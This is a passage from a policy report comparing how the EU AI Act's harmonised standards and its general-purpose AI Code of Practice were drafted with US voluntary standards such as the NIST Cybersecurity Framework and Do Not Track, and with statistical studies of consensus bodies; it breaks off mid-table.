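CEN-CENELEC answers that the working groups still see each draft and that the enquiry remains open to everyone. The package leaves fewer opportunities to block a text, but national bodies can still reject a draft at the enquiry. I think this reduction is defensible for a standard that is years late, provided that the corrected version follows quickly. CEN-CENELEC promised that work on it would begin immediately after publication.

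A year later, the measures had produced little that anyone could use. The Parliament's researchers found in October 2026 that every standard except the one on quality management was still under development. The drafting group probably contributed little to that standard, because CEN-CENELEC was already preparing to launch the standard's public enquiry when it announced the measures.

### How the Omnibus law moved the duties

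The EU dealt with the missing standards mainly by postponing the duties that depended on them. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the start of many high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and education. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts and medical devices, it moved the start from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

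Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) calls the reasons for the postponement operational. Besides the late standards, it mentions that several countries had been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. The late standards were therefore an important cause of the postponement, but perhaps not sufficient on their own.

The new dates are fixed. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed that the duties begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with a final date in case this never happened. Companies that disliked the duties would have benefited from delay, since each month the committee lost would have postponed the duties by a month, up to the final date. Fixed dates remove this direct reward. But legislators have now moved fixed dates once, and The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026)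 warns companies not to plan on a further extension.

Some effects of the postponement will continue after it ends. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin must meet them only if its design later changes significantly, although stricter rules apply to systems for public authorities. A company that starts selling a recruitment tool in November 2027 could keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the original dates, the tool would have had to meet them from the start.

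Article 41 also allowed the Commission to adopt common specifications if standards were late or inadequate. The first deadline had passed, no standard had been cited, and a small set of common specifications might have covered the most urgent requirements. In its reply to the Ombudsman in February 2026, the Commission acknowledged that it was concerned about the delay but said it was not planning any common specifications "at this stage". It said it might issue guidance instead, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards turned out to be inadequate.

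The Commission had reasons not to write the standards itself. It said that the committee's work reflected the state of the art and a consensus among industry and society, which officials writing alone could not easily match. In February 2025 it had about a dozen officials reviewing drafts, and writing standards in ten areas would have been a much larger job. The US Copyright Office similarly doubted its own ability to choose technical measures, and in both cases the regulator's reluctance weakened the backstop.

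### Why the standards were late

The timing of the law explains part of the delay. The Commission sent its request fourteen months before the Act's final text was published, so the experts started writing technical requirements while legislators were still changing the bill. After publication, they had nine months until the first deadline. That would have been short even for an easy subject, since the voting alone on one ISO/IEC guide took sixteen weeks. The law's timing explains less of the later delay, because by October 2026 the Act's text had been public for over two years.

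Novelty is a stronger explanation. Adopting an existing international standard would have been quicker, but the Commission judged the one for AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, available since 2023, unsuitable because its concept of "risk" and the aim of its management system differ fundamentally from those in the AI Act. A bank that uses AI to assess loan applications might think first of the risk that borrowers won't repay. The Act also covers the risk that the system wrongly turns down an applicant. A procedure designed to protect the organisation may not detect that harm.

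JTC 21 also declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO/IEC, citing the "specificities of the European context", according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). It therefore had to write more from scratch. A faster route was available, but a standard based on the wrong idea of risk would have failed the Commission's assessment.

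The scope made drafting even harder because the ten areas overlap. A decision about how much risk is acceptable, for instance, affects what the standards on accuracy and human oversight should require. When the Commission reviewed the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together. These problems look more like the result of a difficult drafting job than of a fight between two camps with finished proposals, which is what the war-of-attrition model describes.

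The secretariat complains in its slides that interest in the committee brought in many experts who had never written a standard, which does not fit a simple shortage of experts. It also asks national bodies to make sure that comments are of high quality and reflect a national consensus, which suggests that the committee spent much of its time on comments that met neither condition. This account warrants some caution because the standards bodies were explaining their own lateness.

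Consensus rules probably added delay, because more participants meant more comments to resolve. The boards' decision to cut out the formal vote suggests that they thought so too. But the committee's record suggests that the rules were not the main problem. The same working group handled both quality management and risk management, under the same rules and leadership, and finished quality management well before risk management. Quality management had a long history in other industries, so the group could borrow a good deal from them. Companies have much less experience of judging what risk to someone's fundamental rights is acceptable. One comparison can't settle the question, but it suggests that the subject caused more of the delay than the procedure did.

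It is unclear whether industry stalled on purpose, but some companies wanted more time. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European firms, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause, but in November the Commission gave way and proposed one for high-risk systems.

But companies that wanted the law delayed did not necessarily obstruct the standards. As long as the August 2026 date seemed firm, most companies had good reason to want standards, because without them they would have faced the same duties with less certainty. Telephone carriers were in a similar position under the US wiretapping law. Once a postponement seemed likely, companies had less reason to hurry. I know of no direct evidence that they slowed the drafting, but outsiders would be unlikely to find any, because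 the committee's minutes and its members' affiliations are not public.

### The complaint about transparency and balance

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that studies corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about this secrecy in July 2025. It argued that large technology companies dominated JTC 21. It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants disclose their clients. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September.

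The legal argument rests on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and expected the Commission to monitor their development in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards. The complainant reasoned that if the public has a right to read these rules, it should also be able to find out who wrote them.

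The European Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the ruling on disclosure does not cover drafts and minutes. It also said that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell standards and sometimes drafts. DIN, for example, charges from €173.40 for the risk management draft. The Commission also declined to apply its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to the committee, saying they would exclude the AI companies whose technical knowledge the committee needs.

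The Commission addressed balance by citing a March 2025 questionnaire, which found that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is weak evidence against the charge of domination, because an "independent" may be a consultant with corporate clients, and a count of members does not show who writes the text or attends every meeting. The Commission could see only which national body had appointed each expert.

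Four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions have seats on the committee through an EU scheme. The Commission pays each of them between about €366,000 and €1.65 million a year for their work across all subjects. Small Business Standards, the best funded, leads the working group responsible for quality management and risk management. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, while the environmental group mostly monitors the work. So organised interests outside large companies have some influence on the committee, though the Commission concedes that the time and cost of taking part remain a problem for them.

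In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote that the Commission had clarified its monitoring but left important questions about transparency open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026). On 27 November she asked the Commission for more transparency, according to the headline of the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Publishing affiliations would be a modest step and would not slow the drafting much. It would let others test the claim that industry dominates, which neither side can settle with the information now available.

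### How the Code of Practice was written

The AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. All of them must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classifies as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

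Article 56 required the Commission's AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice explaining how to meet these duties. The codes were due by 2 May 2025. If no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, when the duties began, the Commission could set common rules itself but, as under article 41, did not have to.

Drafting began on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants from AI companies, universities, civil society and the creative industries. The AI Office had chosen thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways of reducing systemic risk. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, collected comments on each, and decided what to change. Participants could argue with the chairs but could not vote to reject a draft.

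The final Code appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late. The Commission and the member states' AI Board judged it adequate on 1 August, one day before the duties took effect. The Code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and one on safety and security for those with systemic-risk models. Under the safety chapter, a company writes a framework for managing systemic risks, evaluates its models, and reports the results to the AI Office.

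The commitments are mostly about organisation and process, and Commitment 8 is typical. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a company must decide who oversees systemic risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors their management, and who provides assurance. It must give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk. The Code does not specify how many people or how much computing power is enough.

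### Who signed and what signing brings

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, had about two dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Many of the others were small firms that do not train frontier models. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the copyright provisions. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the list.

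Meta refused to sign the Code, but companies that don't sign still have all the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models and must show the Commission that they meet them in some other adequate way. Signatories can use the Code to show this. The Commission said it would focus on whether signatories follow the Code, while other companies might receive more requests for information. It can also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine.

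These benefits are smaller than those of a harmonised standard. The European Parliament's researchers point out that the Commission presents the Code as a comparable compliance tool, but only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, so no company could obtain that presumption by following one.

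The Commission promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Its power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand information and carry out its own evaluations.

By December 2026 those powers were only four months old, too short a time for investigations to show how well companies follow the Code. The meaning of some parts of the Code is also still unsettled. The analysis of Commitment 8, which the Commission published in late October, aimed to explain how companies should interpret the commitment and what they should do first. It focused on the division of responsibilities as the part most in need of clarification. An inspector would have trouble proving a breach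 of that part until the Commission and the companies agree on what it requires.

### What explains the difference

| | High-risk standards | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the text | Working groups of JTC 21 | Independent chairs and vice-chairs |
| Who could block it | National standards bodies | None of the participants |
| First deadline | April 2025 | 2 May 2025 |
| Start of the legal duties | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | 2 August 2025, as planned |
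| Written? | One standard cited by October 2026 | Yes, in July 2025 |
| Adopted? | Too early to say | By most leading Western developers, but not Meta, and only partly by xAI |
| Followed? | Too early to say | No reliable evidence yet |
| Effective? | Unknown | Unknown |

The independent chairs probably made the largest procedural difference. Like the neutral member in Farrell and Simcoe's model, they could end a deadlock, and they could do so with every new draft. Wide participation also need not give everyone a veto. The process had nearly 1,000 participants, but their comments were advisory, so a text could still appear within ten months.

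The companies' incentives also helped. The duties already existed and applied to each company whether or not it signed, so free-riding was not a problem. The six companies in the White House accord have no comparable legal duty behind their promises. The Code also mattered most to perhaps a dozen large developers with similar products, while high-risk systems range from medical devices to exam-marking software.

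Both processes had fixed dates and optional backstops on paper, so these features alone cannot explain why only the Code was finished. The Code may have succeeded because its legal deadline held, but the deadline may also have held because the chairs finished in time. If they had still been arguing in August 2025, the Commission might have postponed the duties the Code covers as well, as it later proposed for high-risk systems.

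Critics thought that drafting the Code so quickly had done harm, though they disagreed about who was harmed. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in April 2025 that model developers had dedicated workshops with the chairs while other participants had less access. Associations of authors and publishers said the final text failed to protect their work. The second draft had required every signatory to assess large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. The final Code lists four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies still have to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, but this leaves much more to their judgement.

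Meta complained that the text demanded too much. Criticism from both directions makes it hard to describe the Code as simply what industry wanted, though it doesn't prove that the chairs found the right balance. The change on discrimination is better evidence that the Code became less ambitious than the complaints about access are, because anyone can compare the drafts. But it doesn't show that speed was the cause, since lobbying or a different view of what counts as a systemic risk could have led to the same change in a slower process.

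The Code was also easier to finish because it left the most technical questions open. It calls for companies to evaluate dangerous capabilities with rigorous, state-of-the-art methods but, like the International Network's guidance, does not fix the tasks, the number of attempts or the scoring. JTC 21 has to write requirements that leave no room for arbitrary choices. An equally strict standard for general-purpose models would have to specify the details that the Code's chairs left to the companies.

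## Case histories: voluntary standards that governments encouraged outside AI

The companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice already had legal duties, and the Code offered a way to meet them. US officials have several times asked industry to agree on a common text when companies had no such duty. Two of these efforts, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and a method of listing software components, did well enough that federal buyers adopted them. Two others went badly. Do Not Track, a privacy signal for web browsers, never became a finished standard, and consumer groups walked out of talks on facial recognition.

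### How NIST wrote the Cybersecurity Framework

The framework began as a substitute for a law. In 2012 Senators Joe Lieberman and Susan Collins proposed mandatory minimum security standards for the computer networks behind essential services such as gas pipelines. According to Power Magazine, the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups objected so strongly that the sponsors made the standards voluntary. The Chamber also opposed the voluntary version, as a senator complained in the Congressional Record.

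Under the revised bill, companies would have drafted the security practices, and a council of federal departments would have checked that they were adequate. In return for joining, companies would have received some protection from liability after an attack, faster security clearances and priority technical help. In August 2012 a Senate motion to end debate on the bill failed 52–46, eight votes short of the 60 required (Rosenzweig, *Cybersecurity Act of 2012*, 2012). A second attempt in November also fell short, 51–47.

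Before the second vote, Lieberman told the Senate he had reluctantly given up mandatory standards. In the speech, printed in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Senate Rejects Second Chance to Safeguard Most Critical Cyber Networks*, he said the sponsors had feared "a race to the bottom" in which some companies would save money by neglecting security. He expected the president to issue an executive order if the bill failed, but pointed out that an order could not protect companies from liability.

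*Executive Order 13636* (2013), which President Obama signed on 12 February, gave NIST 240 days to publish a preliminary framework and a year to publish the final one, using existing consensus standards as far as possible. Agencies that regulated essential services had to review whether their own rules were strong enough and propose action if they were not. But the order gave the agencies no new powers, so only companies whose regulator already had enough authority faced a threat of stricter rules.

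NIST asked the public for information two weeks later, held five open workshops and took comments on the preliminary version for 45 days, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2014). It published the final text on 12 February 2014, exactly a year after the order. NIST's *Update on the Cybersecurity Framework* (2014) describes the agency as a convener, but the order made NIST responsible for publication, so no participant could block the text by objecting. Early in the process, NIST had promised not to introduce new standards where existing voluntary ones would do, which left participants with less to disagree about.

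The framework lists outcomes that an organisation might want to achieve, sorted under five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Version 1.1, from 2018, has 108 outcomes, one of which is that staff analyse suspicious events to understand attackers' targets and methods. The framework refers readers to existing standards for ways to achieve the outcomes. A company describes what it achieves now, chooses what it wants to achieve, and works towards that. It can also place itself on one of four tiers, from "partial" to "adaptive". NIST sets no minimum. According to NIST (2024), version 2.0 added a sixth function, "Govern", which concerns how senior leaders weigh cybersecurity against other business risks.

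### How many organisations use it, and with what effect

By October 2021 people had downloaded the framework about 1.6 million times, and several foreign governments had adopted it. But downloads are poor evidence of use, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has spent years trying to get better evidence.

Nine federal agencies share responsibility for 16 sectors of essential services. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) found that none of the nine had measured how far organisations in their sectors had implemented the framework. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) reports that by November 2021 the agencies had measured this for some organisations in only three of the 16 sectors. The web page for GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) gives a few more figures in progress notes that run into 2025.

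| Sector | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors | About 95% of contracts, leaving out off-the-shelf products, contained a related security clause in 2020 | Shows what contracts required, not what contractors did |
| Federal agencies | 71 of 96 were at risk or high risk in 2018, partly because they lacked elements of the framework | Use had been compulsory for only a year |
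| Water | 146 of 264 utilities eligible for a voluntary assessment had adopted it by 2021 | The country has tens of thousands of water systems |
| Energy | 71% of those who answered a poll used it, most of them together with another model | The poll went to experts at only 77 companies |
| Information technology | 63 of 100 small and medium-sized firms used it | The sector has thousands of firms |
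| Hospitals | Hospitals that answered a survey had adopted 70.7% of it | Hospitals with weak security may not have answered |
| Food and agriculture | Improvements from its use still unknown in January 2025 | Firms were unwilling to share information |

Most of these figures come from organisations that chose to answer, and careful organisations are probably more willing to describe their security. The framework seems popular among such organisations, but the figures aren't enough to estimate its use across the whole economy.

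Evidence of improvement is scarcer still. The 146 water utilities reported carrying out 38% of the framework's activities at first and 50% after two follow-up assessments. The gain is worthwhile, but the utilities had volunteered and received federal help, and nobody compared them with similar utilities that had not. In the energy sector, only 12 of the 57 people who answered questions about using the framework reported better basic security practices. The Defense Department later reported that security practices improved by an average of 42% among contractors that went through its assessment more than once.

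All of these figures count security practices, and a company can adopt more practices without suffering fewer successful attacks. The closest thing to a measure of harm comes from the Department of Homeland Security, which scanned the networks of organisations enrolled in a free service and found that the average number of flaws attackers were known to exploit fell between April 2022 and June 2023. Organisations learn about such flaws from the scans, so the service could have caused the decline without the framework.

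### How parts of it became binding

In May 2017 another executive order, number 13800, directed the heads of federal agencies to use the framework to manage their agencies' cybersecurity risks. Each agency could still choose how to adopt it, according to FedScoop's *Agencies need to better track adoption of cyber framework in critical infrastructure*. The order also required agencies to report on their risks, and the White House budget office used those reports to assess 96 agencies.

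The Defense Department's contracts require many suppliers to follow NIST Special Publication 800-171, a set of security requirements for protecting sensitive government information on contractors' systems. The department has matched these requirements to the functions of the framework, so GAO counts them as evidence of adoption. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that the department did not consistently track whether contractors met the requirements.

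Elsewhere, the framework has gradually entered state and federal regulations and the conditions of federal grants, according to National Law Review's *NIST Expands Cybersecurity Framework with Release of Version 2.0* (2024). This may matter for adoption, because Treasury officials told GAO that financial firms were unlikely to adopt the framework unless their regulators required it. The industry had already written its own version, matched to existing rules, and was asking regulators to recognise it.

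For pipelines, the government went straight to mandates. In May 2021, criminals attacked the Colonial Pipeline Company with ransomware, which led to fuel shortages in several states. Within weeks, the Department of Homeland Security ordered owners of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents, then added rules on protective measures and contingency plans. By 2026 there were so many binding federal rules on cybersecurity that GAO was examining where they overlapped. This growth suggests that the voluntary framework had not solved the problem, although a rising threat could have led to the same rules even if the framework worked well.

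### Do Not Track

Advertising companies track people across websites to learn what they might buy. Do Not Track was a browser setting that let users object. A browser with the setting turned on adds a short line to each request it sends, indicating that the user does not want to be tracked. The browser can't enforce this, so the signal works only if websites and advertising companies choose to respect it.

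The US government encouraged the idea without requiring it. Staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, endorsed it in December 2010. In February 2012 an alliance of advertising trade groups promised at a White House event to respect a browser signal. By then the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web, had set up a working group of browser makers, advertisers, privacy advocates and others.

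The group had to write two documents. One defined the signal, and the group had largely finished it by 2013, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018). The other, W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019), had to set out what a website must do when it receives the signal, but the members could not agree on what counted as tracking.

If someone with Do Not Track turned on visited a shoe shop's website and then read a newspaper online, privacy groups and advertisers could agree that the newspaper should not show her advertisements based on her visit to the shop. But privacy groups also wanted to stop the advertising company from recording that the same person had visited both sites. Advertisers thought Do Not Track limited only how companies used such data, and they wanted to keep collecting it for purposes such as market research.

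The dispute got worse in 2012, when Microsoft announced that a new version of Internet Explorer would send the signal by default. Advertisers would lose little by respecting the wishes of the few people who look for a privacy setting, but they could lose a large share of their audience by respecting a default. They argued that a default did not express anyone's choice.

In September 2013 the advertising alliance left the group. Co-chairman Peter Swire had left shortly before and doubted that the W3C could finish, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort*. Consumer Watchdog also reported that when the remaining members voted on whether to continue, some privacy advocates joined advertisers in asking to end the talks. Microsoft wanted to continue. In terms of the war-of-attrition model, both main camps had come to prefer no standard to the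 one they were likely to get.

The W3C continued its work for another five years. In the last phase it looked for a use for the signal under European privacy law, which often requires websites to obtain consent for tracking, according to W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group*. But websites could meet this legal duty by asking for consent in other ways, so it gave them little reason to adopt the signal.

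The group closed on 17 January 2019. The final version of its technical specification, W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, says that too few organisations had deployed the signal to justify making it a full standard. A month later Apple removed the setting from its Safari browser. The University of Oxford's *Do Not Track* (2020) notes that the setting could even help trackers, who can identify a browser by an unusual combination of settings.

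The group had limited success on the four tests. It nearly completed a standard for the signal, but its standard for how websites should obey the signal was disputed. All the major browsers adopted the signal, but few websites did, so it can't have reduced tracking much. Twitter and Pinterest promised to respect it, though *The End of Do Not Track* notes that without a standard, such companies decided for themselves which tracking to stop. No law required this work, but it ended much as the cable committee and the copyright provision did, because one side could do without an agreement.

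### Facial recognition and software components at the same agency

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, has run several voluntary processes in which companies and campaigners meet to agree on a text. Two are worth comparing because they ended very differently.

The facial recognition process began in December 2013. According to Mintz's *Recognizable Faces Disappear From Facial Recognition Meetings* (2015), its aim was a voluntary but enforceable code of conduct. Companies could choose whether to adopt such a code, but the FTC could take action against a company that publicly promised to follow it and then broke that promise.

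After sixteen months, nine consumer and privacy groups withdrew together from the NTIA facial recognition process. In *Privacy Advocates Statement on NTIA Facial Recognition Process* (Electronic Frontier Foundation, 2015), they said they could not get industry to agree even that a company should get permission before using facial recognition to identify a stranger walking down a public street. Susan Grant of the Consumer Federation of America argued in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw* (2015) that companies had no incentive to accept anything that might restrict their business.

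Another participant, the law professor Alvaro Bedoya, gave a more specific explanation in Computerworld's *Privacy groups quit US talks on facial recognition standards*. He said most of the leading companies already let customers decide whether to turn facial recognition on, but their trade associations defended a less protective position. An association has to keep all its members happy, so it may argue for what the least willing members want. If Bedoya was right, a small group of leading companies might have accepted a rule that the associations refused.

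Industry saw more common ground. The e-commerce association NetChoice said it could agree on transparency, notice, data security and some user control, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Privacy Groups Quit US Talks on Facial Recognition Tech* (2015). The talks continued without the nine groups and produced a set of recommendations in June 2016. Consumer advocates replied in U.S. PIRG's *So-called Multi-Stakeholder Process Was Skewed To Business* (2016) that the text did not deserve to be called "best practices". The process therefore passes the first test only in that it produced a document. I know of no good evidence that companies changed their practices because of it.

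In 2018 NTIA started talks about a much less contentious subject, the software bill of materials. This is a list of the components inside a program, like the ingredients list on a packet of food. Most programs contain code written by other people. If someone finds a dangerous flaw in a common component, a hospital that has these lists can search them to see which of its systems are affected, instead of asking every supplier and waiting for replies.

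The participants published guidance on how to make and share these lists. In May 2021 an executive order on cybersecurity required NTIA to define the minimum elements of a list, which NTIA did that July. A list must give, among other things, the supplier, name and version of each component, but it does not have to show that any component is safe.

Federal purchasing rules then gave software suppliers a reason to follow secure development practices. In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to obtain a signed form from producers, confirming that they followed such practices, before using certain products. Agencies could also ask for a bill of materials but did not have to, so the purchasing rules never made one compulsory for every supplier.

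The Trump administration has since withdrawn most of that support. It first dropped a plan to write the form into the general federal purchasing regulations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). On 23 January 2026, it also cancelled the requirement to collect the form. OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) calls the earlier rules "unproven and burdensome" and lets each agency decide what assurance it needs. Agencies may still use the form, and may write contracts that require the producer to supply a current bill of materials on request. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes this as a move away from a single approach for all agencies.

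One agency could now require the list from a supplier while another doesn't. The format still exists, and the memorandum refers agencies to an August 2025 draft update of the minimum elements. But there are no reliable figures on how many suppliers produce accurate lists or how many attacks the lists have prevented. The memorandum calls the old rules unproven but gives no figures to show whether they worked.

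### What separates the cases

| | Cybersecurity Framework | Software bill of materials | Do Not Track | Facial recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost? | The organisation that uses it, which also benefits | Suppliers, for their customers' benefit | Advertisers and publishers, for readers' benefit | Companies, for the public's benefit |
| Who controlled the text? | NIST | Participants at first, then NTIA for the minimum elements | A working group with chairs from industry and a privacy group | Participants, mainly industry after June 2015 |
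| Did it need a hard threshold? | No | No | Yes, on what tracking to stop | Yes, on when to ask permission |
| Who stands behind it? | Federal agencies, the Defense Department and some regulators | Federal buyers, if they choose | Nobody in the US | The FTC, but only for broken promises |
| Written? | Yes | Yes | Mostly, but never as a full standard | Yes, without the consumer groups |
| Adopted? | Widely, though reliable figures are few | By some suppliers and buyers | By browsers, but few websites | No good evidence |
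| Followed? | In part, by organisations that report | Unknown | Rarely | Unknown |
| Effective? | Unknown | Unknown | No | Unknown |

Both NTIA processes were voluntary and had the same convener, which suggests that neither factor explains why one did better. The division of costs is a more likely reason. Providing a list costs a software supplier some money, but the customer who benefits can insist on the list or pay a higher price. People identified by a shop's facial recognition cameras are often not customers of the company that makes the system, and may not know the system exists.

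The framework had an even easier start, because an organisation that improves its security protects itself as well as others. This incentive is weaker where much of the damage falls on outsiders. The fuel shortages after the Colonial attack hurt drivers who had no say in how much the company spent on security.

Many online publishers depend on advertising, so Do Not Track would have reduced their revenue as well as that of large technology companies. The University of Oxford's page argues that a complete ban on tracking would have devastated some publishers' business models. A news site that respected the signal would also have lost revenue to competitors that ignored it. Lieberman had feared the same race to the bottom in cybersecurity.

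A neutral author helps with the first test more than with the others. NIST, like the independent chairs of the EU's Code, could finish its text because it did not need anyone's consent. If a neutral author had settled the meaning of "tracking" in 2013, the W3C might have had a complete standard that year. But the advertisers could still have ignored it, and they had already shown they were willing to leave.

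Thresholds matter because they let each side calculate what it would have to give up for a general aim. Everyone in the facial recognition talks could support "transparency", but a rule about asking permission on a public street would have ended particular uses of the technology. The framework avoided such arguments by letting each organisation choose its own target, and the bill of materials did so by requiring information about components without requiring that they be safe. AI developers could likewise agree on how to report a test without agreeing on which result makes a model too dangerous to release, though they would still have to agree on some numbers, such as how many attempts a model gets.

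The effect of having a buyer or regulator is harder to judge. Both successful cases had one, but federal officials may have supported these texts because they were already useful and uncontroversial. The four features also occur together in these cases: the texts that avoided hard thresholds also cost companies less and attracted buyers. Four cases can't show which feature led to success.

### Whether the framework succeeded by requiring little

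The obvious objection to calling the framework a success is that a company can almost never fail it. A company can choose a modest target, place itself on the lowest tier and truthfully say that it uses the framework. All 12 organisations that GAO interviewed in its 2020 review used it, but some used it only in part. NIST had promised to rely on existing standards, so many companies could adopt it by describing what they already did. The theory of voluntary standards therefore predicts high adoption even if the framework changes nothing.

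Defenders of the framework can reply that a stricter text could not have been adopted. The Senate had just rejected a voluntary scheme that came with rewards, so a demanding one would probably have met even more resistance. A flexible text also gives people a common vocabulary, which makes it possible to measure security and to add requirements later. The budget office could compare 96 federal agencies because it assessed them all against the same five functions. The hospital survey used the framework in a similar way and showed officials where hospitals were weak.

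This reply is convincing that a government that cannot get a demanding standard may do well to publish a flexible one first and build on it. But much of the objection still stands, because someone has to add the stricter requirements. The Defense Department obtained specific commitments by writing more detailed requirements into contracts. Federal agencies had to use the framework itself, and a year later about three-quarters of them were still at risk. A year is a short time to repair old computer systems, but being free to choose how to adopt the framework can't have put much pressure on them.

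The later steps are also slow and reversible. In January 2026, nearly twelve years after NIST published the framework, the Energy Department had not determined how far the energy sector was adopting leading practices against ransomware, according to GAO. That month, the White House withdrew the software attestation rule after less than three and a half years.

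## Statistical studies of consensus bodies and voluntary programmes

The figures on water utilities and the Cybersecurity Framework lacked a comparison with similar utilities that did not use the Framework. Case histories of slow committees also lack a comparison, so they cannot show how long the talks would have taken with less at stake. Statistical studies are designed to provide one by comparing the documents, rules or firms under study with similar ones. They can also start from a complete list of cases, which avoids the bias towards famous failures.

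### Commercial conflict at the Internet Engineering Task Force

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) began as a small body of academic and government researchers. Private companies supplied about half of its participants in 1993 and over 80% by 2001. Over those years its standards took longer to finish, and Simcoe asked whether commercial conflict was the reason.

The data cover 2,601 drafts submitted to IETF working groups between 1993 and 2003 and revised at least once. Simcoe measured commercial interest as the share of organisations on each group's email list that had .com or .net addresses, which he calls the "suit-to-beard ratio". The comparison group is the IETF's informational and experimental documents, which go through the same process as standards, often in the same working group, but carry no endorsement. A slow chair or a difficult technology should delay both kinds of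 document, whereas a dispute over whose design wins should delay only the standards.

Each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the other documents. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points over the period, so the typical standard took about eight months longer, with a margin of error from roughly four months to eleven. When Simcoe compared only documents from the same working group, the effect fell to 5.4 days a point, still too large to attribute to chance. The effect was strongest in areas where companies were inventing new applications, and close to zero in some others. This pattern fits the war-of-attrition model, in which talks last longer when the losing side has more at stake.

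The 7.8 days are the difference between two trends. In the same calculation, an extra point of commercial participation was associated with 4.5 more days for standards and 3.3 fewer for the other documents. Simcoe's larger figure rests on the assumption that standards would also have speeded up if nobody had fought over them. Without that assumption, commercialisation added four to five months.

Conflict also explains only part of the time that standards take. Standards took 774 days on average, compared with 595 for documents without an endorsement. Most of the wait therefore seems to come from writing, reviewing and revising the text, which would still take time even if a government removed every commercial dispute from a standards body.

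Simcoe found a further delay of about five months for standards with authors from universities and non-profit organisations. These authors may have less to offer in a compromise, since they can't trade patent licences or support for somebody else's proposal. This result is less certain, because the delay falls to three months among standards from the same working group, and a difference of that size could be due to chance.

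The study's main weakness is that its two groups were not fixed in advance, because authors sometimes moved their controversial drafts from the standards category to the non-standards one. Correcting for this made the estimated effect larger but much less precise. The study also covers only one body, where a chair can declare "rough consensus" over some objections. It cannot show whether the extra months were wasted. In earlier versions of the paper, slower standards attracted more citations, perhaps because they were better or perhaps only because they dealt with more important subjects.

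### Negotiated rulemaking at US agencies

In negotiated rulemaking, a federal agency invites firms, trade associations, citizen groups and its own staff to agree on a draft rule before the agency publishes it for comment. Agreement must be unanimous unless the committee decides otherwise. If the talks fail, the agency can still write the rule itself, an option that the copyright law of 1998 did not provide. Advocates promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits, and Congress endorsed the method in 1990.

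Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, searched the Federal Register for every negotiated rulemaking that an agency had announced, and found 67 by the end of 1996. Agencies had abandoned 13, another 19 were still pending, and 35 had led to a final rule, though the parties had not always agreed on the text. The slowest, on protecting farmworkers from pesticides, took almost seven years, and one party left the talks.

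For the comparison with ordinary rules, Coglianese used the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had negotiated more rules than any other agency.

| Measure | Negotiated EPA rules | Comparison group |
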